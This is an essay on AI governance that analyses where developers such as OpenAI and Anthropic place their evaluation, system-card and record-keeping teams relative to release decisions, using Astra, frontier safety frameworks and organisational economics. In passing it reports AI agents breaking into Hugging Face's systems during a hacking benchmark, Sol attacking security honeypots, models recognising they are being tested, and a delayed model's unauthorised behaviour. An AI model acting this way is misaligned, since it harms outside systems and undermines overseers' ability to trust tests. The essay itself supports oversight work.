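# Where AI developers should place internal evaluation and documentation teams relative to deployment

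## What do these teams do, and what is the deployment chain?

Companies that build large AI models employ people to test the models, write the documents that describe them to outsiders, and keep records of what the company tested and decided. These people can report to the managers responsible for releasing the model, to an executive without that responsibility, or to the board of directors. The choice matters because nearly everyone else, including customers, regulators and the directors, depends on what they find and write down. Which placement gives the most accurate findings and records is an open question. Making a team more independent of a launch can also leave it knowing less about the model, so independence alone does not settle the question.

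These teams have three distinct jobs. Evaluation is testing a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Documentation is explaining the model and its tests to readers, usually in a system card or a risk report. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues how much danger its models pose. Record-keeping is logging what staff tested and found, what managers decided and who objected, as it happens.

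The deployment chain is the staff and managers responsible for getting a model into use, from training through the release decision to operation. The question of where to place a team is mostly about how separate it should be from this chain.

### One model, from training to monitoring

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient case because OpenAI published dated notices about it before, at and after its release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model) and external deployment, and evaluators have work to do at each stage.

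During training, researchers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test them. The people building the model often do this testing themselves, according to Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), and people who want to ship quickly may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Before release, a separate team may run further tests with prompts that the developers have not seen.

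For Astra, the most important tests concerned hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. Critical is the higher of two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

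OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried about contamination (answers leaking into the training data), so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that were new to the testers. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI declared the model Critical.

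Meanwhile, engineers built safeguards, and red-teamers looked for weaknesses by trying to get past them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Someone who wants to ship the model benefits from a low score on the attack tests, because a high one triggers extra rules, but from a high score on the refusal tests, because a low one holds back the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra before deployment.

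The release decision comes next. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI has since announced that it will rewrite the framework, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

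OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a much shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026), when it released the model. After the release, OpenAI amended the card on three dates in September. Automated monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and can halt a task.

*Path to Astra* describes what OpenAI tested, but it uses "we" almost throughout and doesn't name the team behind any test or identify who the testers reported to.

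### Use before release

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer can also keep a model internal for its entire life and use it to design or train the next model. The same paper lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used internally before release.

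A check tied to launch can therefore come too late. Before anyone outside the company uses a model, thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, or it can take harmful actions by itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) observes that outside checks mostly do not cover this period. Testing can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded to the break-in by tightening its controls on training and testing.

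Under OpenAI's rules, the date of a finding matters because it can determine when safeguards are required. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical rating requires them during development, whatever the release plans. The evaluators' finding about Astra therefore determined when the stricter duty began, and Astra workloads were already running when they reached it. OpenAI paused the workloads that fell short. It also introduced a first period of restricted internal use and a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend and which the model must pass before staff can use it widely. These measures held up work weeks before any launch. BusinessToday reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the new requirements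 were met.

### How the three jobs come apart

Evaluation, documentation and record-keeping can each fail while the other two work. The Astra card contains a small example of a failed evaluation. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly, a mistake that better writing would not have caught.

The alignment section includes results from "honeypot" tests, which OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra in none. OpenAI published those figures on 1 September with a note that they described test conditions and not normal use. On 9 September it amended the card to clarify how the honeypot tests related to Astra's training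 and to the Hugging Face incident, and which of its alignment tests it had built only after training. It also expanded the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The amendment left the honeypot score unchanged but affected how much a careful reader could conclude from it, because a model trained on something close to the test may pass for reasons that do not apply in other settings.

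In the full card, OpenAI names evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, as a limitation. The short overview still gives the favourable alignment result without mentioning this limitation. OpenAI does prominently report there that Astra has become harder to monitor than Sol. Choosing which caveats to include in the short version is documentation work, even when every test behind it is sound.

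Record-keeping is harder to see from outside. Suppose a tester at some developer asks for such a caveat before launch, a manager says no, and the company adds it a week later. The tests were sound, and the published account now is too. But unless someone logged the objection when the tester made it, neither the company nor an auditor can learn that the review overruled a correct warning. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists corrections and their dates, but not who asked for them or when they asked. *Path to Astra* does not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any member dissented. OpenAI may well have good internal records of all this.

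### Six matters of independence

"Outside the chain" sounds like a single property of a team. It is better to ask six questions:

1. Who manages the team and sets its daily priorities?
2. Who sets its pay, promotions and budget?
3. Who chooses the tests? This includes the freedom to run one that nobody asked for, since a developer can avoid a bad result by never looking.
4. Who controls access? Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information such as organisation charts, procedural information such as internal reports, operational information such as staff interviews and incident records, and technical information such as logs and code. A team with only the first two sees the company's description of its work and little of the work.
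5. Who approves publication, and can that person cut a finding or soften it?
6. Who can stop a release, a training run or internal use? This is stop authority, and it differs from the power to advise against something.

A team can be inside the deployment chain on some of these questions and outside it on others. For example, a team in the research division might choose its own tests and see every checkpoint, while the head of research decides its pay and promotions. That team is inside the chain on the first two questions and outside it on the third, and it has good access because it is inside. An evaluator from another organisation has a manager and a career outside the developer, but the developer decides what it can see and may have a say over what it publishes.

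The authority to stop a task can be separate from the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, the monitors on Astra's internal use page people who can halt a workload. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more testing, but leadership can refuse. A company whose safety staff can stop only a task could still truthfully tell the public that they "can stop the model".

### The Three Lines Model

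Many companies, especially banks, already use a standard vocabulary for this kind of distance. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, publishes it as the Three Lines Model. First-line staff provide the product or service and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line staff bring specialist knowledge of risk, monitor the first line and challenge it. Third-line staff are internal auditors, who check how well the others manage risk and report to the board rather than to managers. The IIA issued a new version on 8 July 2026, listed among The IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

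In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) assigns these roles within an AI company. He places research leads, product managers and the executives above them in the first line. He lists system cards as one way the first line could report on risk to the board, which would make the people responsible for building a model also responsible for describing its dangers. A dedicated evaluation team fits the second line, because the institute counts testing, monitoring and reporting on risk as second-line work. Researchers who test their own checkpoints do second-line work while belonging to the first line, which is allowed because the lines describe roles, not departments.

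The IIA also puts support functions in the first line, and public affairs seems to be one of them. If so, moving the writers of a system card from research to public affairs takes them no further from the launch, even though communications and policy staff don't build anything.

According to the institute, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. Internal auditors get much stronger protection on the first four questions. The chief auditor reports mainly to the board, which hires and fires them, approves and funds the plan of work, and secures free access to people and data. But auditors report to managers and the board, not to the public, and they stay independent by taking no management decisions, so a team with the power to block a launch has given up part of an auditor's independence.

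In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, though part of it is weak. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, which doesn't show that risk actually fell more. Schuett also reports the criticism that second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This criticism has some force in AI, where the first line holds the models and the logs.

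So the model is useful for naming the positions a team could have in a company, but it offers little help in choosing between them. The table lists the main options for an evaluation, documentation or record-keeping team, with typical answers to the six questions. A company can change most of these answers without moving the team.

| Placement | Nearest role in the Three Lines Model | Typically outside the chain on | Typically inside the chain, or dependent on it, for |
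|---|---|---|---|
| In the research or product line | First line, even when the work is second-line | Little, perhaps the choice of tests | Management, pay, publication, stop authority; access is easy |
| In a separate risk function | Second line | Daily management, choice of tests | Budget and the release decision, which stay with senior executives |
| Under public affairs or policy | First line, as a support function | Management by researchers | Technical access; publication rests with people who guard the company's reputation |
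| Under the board | Third line, if the team audits and takes no decisions | Management, budget, choice of tests | Day-to-day cooperation over access; no stop authority of its own |
| Outside the company | External assurance provider | Management, promotion | Access, and possibly fees and permission to publish |

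## Where do AI developers place these teams?

AI developers rarely publish organisation charts, so outsiders have to work out where these teams sit from staff announcements, press leaks, and the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. From these sources, outsiders can usually learn who heads a team and who makes the final decision on a release, but seldom who sets an evaluator's pay, who chooses the tests or who can cut a sentence from a system card. OpenAI's arrangements are the best known because the company has reorganised its safety teams several times and reporters have covered the changes.

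### OpenAI puts its safety teams under research

In December 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work between two groups, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* ("OpenAI's head of safety has left the company"). Safety Systems worked on preventing misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment worked on how to keep future, superhuman models safe.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power but dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam,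 "chief futurist", but he has since left too.

These closures probably affected pre-release testing less than you would expect from the teams' names. The work of Johannes Heidecke, who took over Safety Systems in 2024, included the tests for dangerous capabilities, and his group continued after all three teams closed.

The July 2026 merger directly affected the testers. Heidecke was leaving, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Amelia (Mia) Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Glaese probably reports to Chen, since he announced the change, but neither The Next Web nor Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* identifies her manager.

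Chen's stated reason was that safety work should be part of building frontier models, and should influence the main decisions about models, products and launches sooner and more directly. (The Next Web attributes the remark to his note to staff, and Engadget to a statement he gave Wired, which broke the story.) By his reasoning, a safety team that joins at the start can influence the model instead of serving only as a final check before launch. Critics reply that a team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

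Chen was offering safety staff earlier access and more influence, but not a veto. In their reply, the critics don't mention that under this arrangement, people who helped shape a launch may later have to judge whether it was safe, which internal auditors are supposed to avoid. And because Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, a dispute between a researcher who wants to continue and a tester who wants to wait can end up with one person who answers for both.

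In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, by The Next Web's count. The merger was therefore not a clear change from independent safety teams to integrated ones. It would be hard to compare the quality of OpenAI's findings before and after the merger without an earlier period when the testers were clearly separate, and such a period is difficult to find.

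### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had given its areas of work to senior staff in existing teams.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026) added this reply to her article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which she had based on the Financial Times report, and conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) shows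 that OpenAI gave the same statement to a second outlet. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added her update.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. In both, different senior people are in charge of biological risk and cyber risk, and Constantin notes that OpenAI does not dispute this. Constantin and OpenAI disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. Constantin originally complained that no single team now had the full picture, and OpenAI in effect replied that a single executive does.

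The disagreement is partly about a word, but it also has practical consequences. Somebody has to make sure that "High" means roughly the same thing in biology as in hacking, and to notice when two abilities that look tolerable separately are dangerous together. A standing team can do that as its main job, whereas Jain has to do it alongside the rest of a head of safety's work. It would also help to know which "existing teams" the Financial Times meant, because a biology lead who works among the people building the biology safeguards is in a different position from one who works only with other testers.

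In July, Engadget noted that OpenAI still employed a Head of Preparedness, whom it had hired earlier in the year. In its August statement, OpenAI said the subject leads report to Jain but didn't mention the Head of Preparedness, so that person's current responsibilities are unclear.

The reported motive is also uncertain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) describes "staff cuts" ahead of a stock market listing, after Sam Altman asked employees to drop side projects. Constantin, using the same Financial Times report, found no sign that anyone had lost a job. If she is right, OpenAI reassigned staff without reducing the number who test for catastrophic risks.

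### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, is the best guide to these teams' formal powers. Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership. Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, which weakens the group further than its advisory status alone would.

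The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership. It can examine the company's processes, review decisions, and require reports and information from leadership. If necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which gives people outside management stop authority.

The committee's weakness is that the reports it can demand come from leadership, and directors are unlikely to reverse a decision if they never learn that a tester objected to it. The provisions that Stelling and colleagues quote do not give evaluators a direct route to the committee. OpenAI may have one in practice, and its planned rewrite of the framework could change the committee's powers.

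OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of how the arrangement works under strain. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay on 28 September 2026, citing security concerns that its own researchers had raised. Jain, now described as head rather than interim head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

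So safety staff inside the research organisation can raise a concern that ends in a delay. But Beaumont does not report who decided to delay the release. Jain may have been able to refuse it herself, in which case her office has more power than it has under the framework, or leadership may have decided after hearing her, as the framework provides. It is also hard to credit the structure for the delay because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

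### Who writes OpenAI's system cards

The clearest evidence comes from David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* criticising its culture. He wrote that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

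Reporters disagree about David Robinson's job. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls him Safety Transparency Lead. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him leader of the Safety Systems team, and Kommersant calls him head of the safety department. The last two titles are probably wrong, because Heidecke and then Jain headed Safety Systems. Robinson most likely led a smaller group within it. Mint adds that he worked on developing and sharing system cards, and that he joined in 2023 as head of policy planning and moved to safety in 2024.

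If that reading is correct, OpenAI's documentation staff sit with its safety staff rather than in communications, and since July 2026 they and the testers have both been under the research and safety vice president. That should give the documentation staff easy access to results, but it also means that one senior manager could in principle soften both the tests and the descriptions of them. None of these accounts covers who approves a card's final text, or what happens when the writer and a research manager disagree about a sentence.

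In the passages these outlets report, Robinson criticises OpenAI's pace and culture. He thinks the company sprints from launch to launch without enough care and relies too much on fixing problems after they appear. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson doesn't appear to blame the reporting line. This is only weak evidence that placement wasn't the problem, since an essay for a general magazine is an odd place to discuss organisation charts, but he had run the documentation for 12 launches and was in a good position to recognise a placement problem.

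Wherever such staff sit, OpenAI remains their employer. Kommersant reports that the company had earlier dismissed three researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. The short report doesn't give the researchers' side or identify their teams, so it is unclear whether any of them tested models. Still, researchers can lose their jobs for taking information outside the company, which makes the internal routes to the board more important.

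### Anthropic moves a testing team to public benefit

In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a unit to tell the public what the company learns about the effects of powerful AI as it builds its models. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads it with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic put three existing research teams into the institute. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

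Of the three, the Frontier Red Team does the work that most resembles pre-release evaluation, and its new position doesn't fully match any of the usual placements. In some ways it looks like a move to public affairs, because the institute exists to communicate with people outside the company and Anthropic is hiring analysts to broadcast its work. But Anthropic kept the institute separate from its Public Policy department, which is led by Sarah Heck and argues for the company's positions on matters such as export controls. The institute's staff are machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists.

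How far the institute sits from the deployment chain depends on facts that Anthropic left out of the announcement. It did not state who Clark reports to, who sets his budget, or whether he can publish a damaging result without anyone's approval. Anthropic did promise that the institute would report candidly and use information that only the builders of frontier models have. But a company's promise of candour about its own unit should count for little until there is an awkward finding to test it on.

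It is also unclear from the announcement how much of the release testing moved. If the Frontier Red Team still runs the capability tests that feed into Anthropic's release decisions, Anthropic has taken an important check out of the research organisation, which is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI did four months later. But another group may run those tests, in which case the institute received a team that explores what models can do but doesn't affect when they ship. The announcement also doesn't identify who writes Anthropic's system cards.

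Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's own alignment methods and tests. This team is not among the three that Anthropic listed as moving. So even if the move is interpreted in the way most favourable to the teams' independence, Anthropic divided its internal critics between at least two parts of the company.

### Anthropic's scaling officer and trust

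Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, this officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and ensures that the policy has enough resources. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards go to the officer and the chief executive, who together make the final determination and then share it with the board. Internal teams can inform that determination "in some circumstances".

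The officer therefore has stop authority that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks, but may not be independent. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second. The officer seems to be partly in the chain, because approving a deployment is ordinarily a management decision.

The same person also receives anonymous reports from staff who think Anthropic is breaking its policy, so an employee who believes a deployment broke the rules may be complaining to someone who approved it. Anthropic anticipated at least part of this problem, since it committed to a procedure for taking complaints about the officer's conduct to board members. It also promised to protect people who report problems from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments protect individual testers wherever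 their team sits in the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body outside the board, and the company consults it on changes to the policy. Before a deployment, the trust receives the decision, the Safeguards Report and any feedback from inside and outside the company. None of the provisions Stelling and colleagues describe lets it veto a release. The trust is further removed from management than OpenAI's board, which can reverse a release decision, but has less formal power over any single launch.

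Some of this may be out of date. Anthropic issued version 3 of the policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing, and their scores for the company appear to be based on the earlier version. They note that the new version removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, and that the company publicly explained its reasons at length.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers have published less about their safety teams than about their safety procedures. The descriptions below rely on Stelling and colleagues' reading of their frameworks, and a company may have better arrangements than it has written down.

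Amazon is unusually specific about who must be told about a bad result. If a test shows that a model exceeds one of Amazon's critical capability thresholds, the evaluation team must report this to senior leadership, in particular the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. These may not be the people who manage the evaluators or set their pay. But because only one of the three runs the team that built the model, a development chief could not easily suppress the result alone.

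However, the rule covers only results above the threshold. If the evaluators find a model just below it and suspect that better prompting would have pushed it over, the rule does not require them to tell the security officer, although a second opinion would be most useful in such borderline cases.

Microsoft delegates risk decisions to specific types of senior executive and has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define that officer's duties. Microsoft is the only one of the five companies whose framework is subject to independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only whether staff followed the procedure. Microsoft also gives staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and protects them from retaliation.

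Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3, published in September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may be working exactly as before, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who might hear an evaluator's objection.

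Meta describes a leadership team that makes decisions and consultation with outside experts where relevant, but doesn't explicitly give anyone the role of challenging management. xAI commits to regular reviews of whether it follows its own framework, but doesn't make those reviews independent. It protects whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to the public. Between February and August 2025, it dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several other places.

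### How the frameworks scored on oversight and challenge

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A score of 100% means the published text fully met a criterion. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. The table gives the results for the seven developers discussed here, including their scores on four criteria that concern whether anyone can check or resist management.

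| Developer | Governance overall | Challenge to management | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 50% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
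| Meta | 15% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

Anthropic leads overall but scores half as much as OpenAI on challenge to management, because it asks for feedback at its own discretion and has no standing group whose job is to push back. OpenAI has such a group but scores only 50%, because leadership can decide without it. The two companies have roughly opposite strengths and weaknesses, so the overall ranking isn't much use for choosing between their designs.

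Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and scoring involves judgement. Like them, I would not read these numbers as measures of how safe or honest a company is. Google DeepMind lost marks on advice and challenge when it stopped naming its councils, and would have lost them even if nothing had changed inside the company. G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, above OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

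The scores are more informative about what companies could adopt. A framework combining the best governance provision from each of the twelve would score 75%, far above the median and higher than the equivalent figure for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues argue that this is because risk officers, board committees and internal auditors already exist in other industries, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of AI may not exist yet. If they are right, companies could give evaluators a way to bypass their own managers without inventing new structures.

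All twelve companies scored zero on a related commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference or suppression.

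## How does a team's position change what it finds and reports?

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any new model that can solve half of a certain class of hacking tasks, and tests this on a sample of 100 tasks. Two equally skilled and honest testers could run the test. One works for the manager who has promised the model to customers in five weeks, and the other works for a risk executive who has made no such promise. The two testers can produce different results and different documents without either of them writing anything false.

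### From the choice of test to the date of the report

The testers first have to decide what to test besides hacking. One of them might suspect that the model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is monitoring it. No rule requires a test for this, and the tester who reports to the launch manager already has a full schedule, so she may never run one.

Testers also need time. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't move, the obvious way to make up the time is to shorten testing. The launch manager can make that decision alone if the tester works for her, but otherwise has to ask someone else.

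Even within the time available, testers can put more or less effort into bringing out a dangerous ability. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools and letting it try again. Suppose the model can complete a particular attack on one attempt in ten. Ten independent attempts will reveal this ability about 65% of the time, and twenty about 88%. A tester who stops after one attempt will usually see the model fail, and can honestly report that it failed the task.

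Suppose the model solves 47 of the 100 tasks, which is below the threshold. The sampling error is about five points either way, so the true rate could easily be above half. One tester reports that the model is under the threshold, and the other reports that the test can't rule out its being over. OpenAI reported in the second way in August, when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. Testers may also check an unwelcome score for mistakes more carefully than a welcome one. If the launch manager's tester corrects for three faulty tasks that inflated the score but never looks for faulty tasks that lowered it, the corrected score will still be biased, even though each correction is right.

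The remaining differences arise when the team writes up its findings. "The model showed some ability on hacking tasks" and "the model solved 47 of 100 tasks, three short of the threshold" can both be true of the same model, but only the second would make a director ask a question. A writer can keep a caveat in the full document and leave it out of the summary, as OpenAI did with evaluation awareness in its short overview of Astra. A manager can also ask for one more check before the finding goes to leadership, which is often sensible but can delay the finding until after the launch.

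The risk executive's tester is under pressure too, because her manager will get the blame for a missed danger but not for a needless delay. That gives her a reason to read 47 as a failure and describe it in alarming terms. She may also choose worse tests, because she knows less about how the builders trained the model.

### Multiplying three chances

In a simple model, a real problem in an AI system changes the decision with probability d × r × a, where d is the chance that the team finds the problem, r is the chance that the team then reports it without softening it, and a is the chance that the decision-maker acts on the report.

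Test choice, time and elicitation effort mostly affect d, while wording and omission affect r. Delay lowers a because the decision-maker may already have committed to the launch. A generous reading of a threshold could affect d or r, depending on whether the tester recognised the problem before explaining it away.

Here is one release with invented numbers:

| Placement | d | r | a | Chance that the problem changes the decision |
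|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Fully outside | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Inside, with a separate reporting line | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Inside the chain, under heavier pressure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The team inside the chain sees every checkpoint and has the managers' trust, but it softens half of what it finds. The outside team is almost perfectly candid but still does worse, because it misses six problems in ten and leadership acts on only half of its reports. If heavier pressure cuts the inside team's candor, r, from 0.5 to 0.2, the outside team does better. The two perform equally well when r is about 0.3, so choosing between them requires knowing how candid the inside team is, which is hard for people outside the company to find out. Studies of how pay and appointment affect checkers give some idea of how far r can fall.

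The separate reporting line scores highest because the example assumes, using invented numbers, that the team keeps most of its access and influence. The calculation isn't evidence that a real team would. In this calculation, a very low value for any one of the three terms makes the result low, however high the other two are.

A company could also keep both of the first two teams. If they missed or softened problems independently, the chance that at least one of them changed the decision would be 1 − (0.68 × 0.81), or about 0.45, as good as the separate reporting line. But both teams ultimately report to the same leadership, and a leader who ignores one may well ignore the other.

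The model also leaves out false alarms. A team that declared every release dangerous would have d and r both equal to 1, so it would score well on this measure until leadership began to ignore its warnings.

### What staff tell a team that reports upward

The model's biggest flaw is that it assumes each of the three chances can change without affecting the others. Suppose a company gives its testers a direct line to the board to raise r. Engineers who used to mention odd behaviour over lunch may wait until they have a fix, or discuss it in a channel that the testers don't read, which would lower d. In the table, if d for the team with the separate reporting line falls from 0.7 to 0.5, its result falls to 0.315, slightly below that of the ordinary team inside the chain.

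Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when a subordinate will volunteer information that makes it easier for his boss to investigate projects herself. In their model, the subordinate looks for a project to propose, and his favourite may differ from hers. He already knows something that would help her, such as which few projects are worth looking at.

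If he tells her, she is more likely to learn enough to pick her own favourite, which gives him on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his. If she learns nothing, she accepts his proposal, so he gets his favourite if he has identified it, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains by telling her only if β is greater than e.

Here the subordinate is an engineer, and the boss is leadership together with the testers who report to it. The engineer might have a 60% chance of getting the launch he wants if leadership stays uninformed. He then tells the testers about the odd checkpoint if he expects a well-informed leadership to leave him with 80% of what he wants, and keeps quiet if he expects 30%. So a separate reporting line should do little damage where engineers and leadership want much the same thing, and a lot where they don't.

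In the same model, a subordinate always gains from having a better-informed boss if the boss can't overrule him. This weighs against giving testers the authority to stop a deployment, because staff might speak more freely to a team with no power over them. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold in richer versions of the model.

The assumption that a boss depends on a subordinate's goodwill for information only partly fits an AI developer. Much of what testers need is in training logs, checkpoints and internal messages, which a company can open to them even if the engineers don't cooperate. But a tester still has to know which of several thousand log files to read, and engineers can keep that to themselves.

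### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole mainly study the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal does best to approve it, as long as her aims are close enough to the subordinate's. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

At an AI developer, the deployment chain usually proposes launching a model. Leadership has formal authority over the decision, but without good information it will tend to approve. An evaluation report is one way to get that information, so its usefulness depends partly on whether leaders have time to read it and can follow it.

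Two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole examine, overload and urgency, are familiar in AI companies. A boss who oversees too many activities to learn about each one approves many proposals that she would have rejected had she understood them. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole model it as the time before a rival product makes the proposed one obsolete, and find that the boss investigates less when this time is shorter. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking at all. A developer that expects a competitor's model next month is in roughly this position.

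A team's position also affects how much effort it makes. Let E be the chance that the boss becomes informed, b the subordinate's benefit from getting his own way, and g′(e) the marginal cost of his effort e. He works until (1 − E)b = g′(e). When the boss is more likely to know the answer herself, effort is worth less to him, so he works less. Giving him the final decision makes him work harder, but it also lets him choose what suits him. Applied to testers, this suggests that stop authority could raise d, since people search harder when their finding will decide the outcome.

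Aghion and Tirole distinguish supervision's effect on initiative from ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Testers' work involves both. Closer supervision should help ensure that they run required tests, but it may discourage the initiative needed to look for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of.

Some of the model's assumptions don't fit AI developers well. In the basic model the subordinate doesn't respond to money, whereas AI staff often hold shares. When Aghion and Tirole add performance pay, a large enough reward makes the subordinate recommend the boss's favourite project. They count this as a success because they judge outcomes by the boss's interests. If the boss's favourite is an early launch, the same pay would make a tester less useful to people outside the company.

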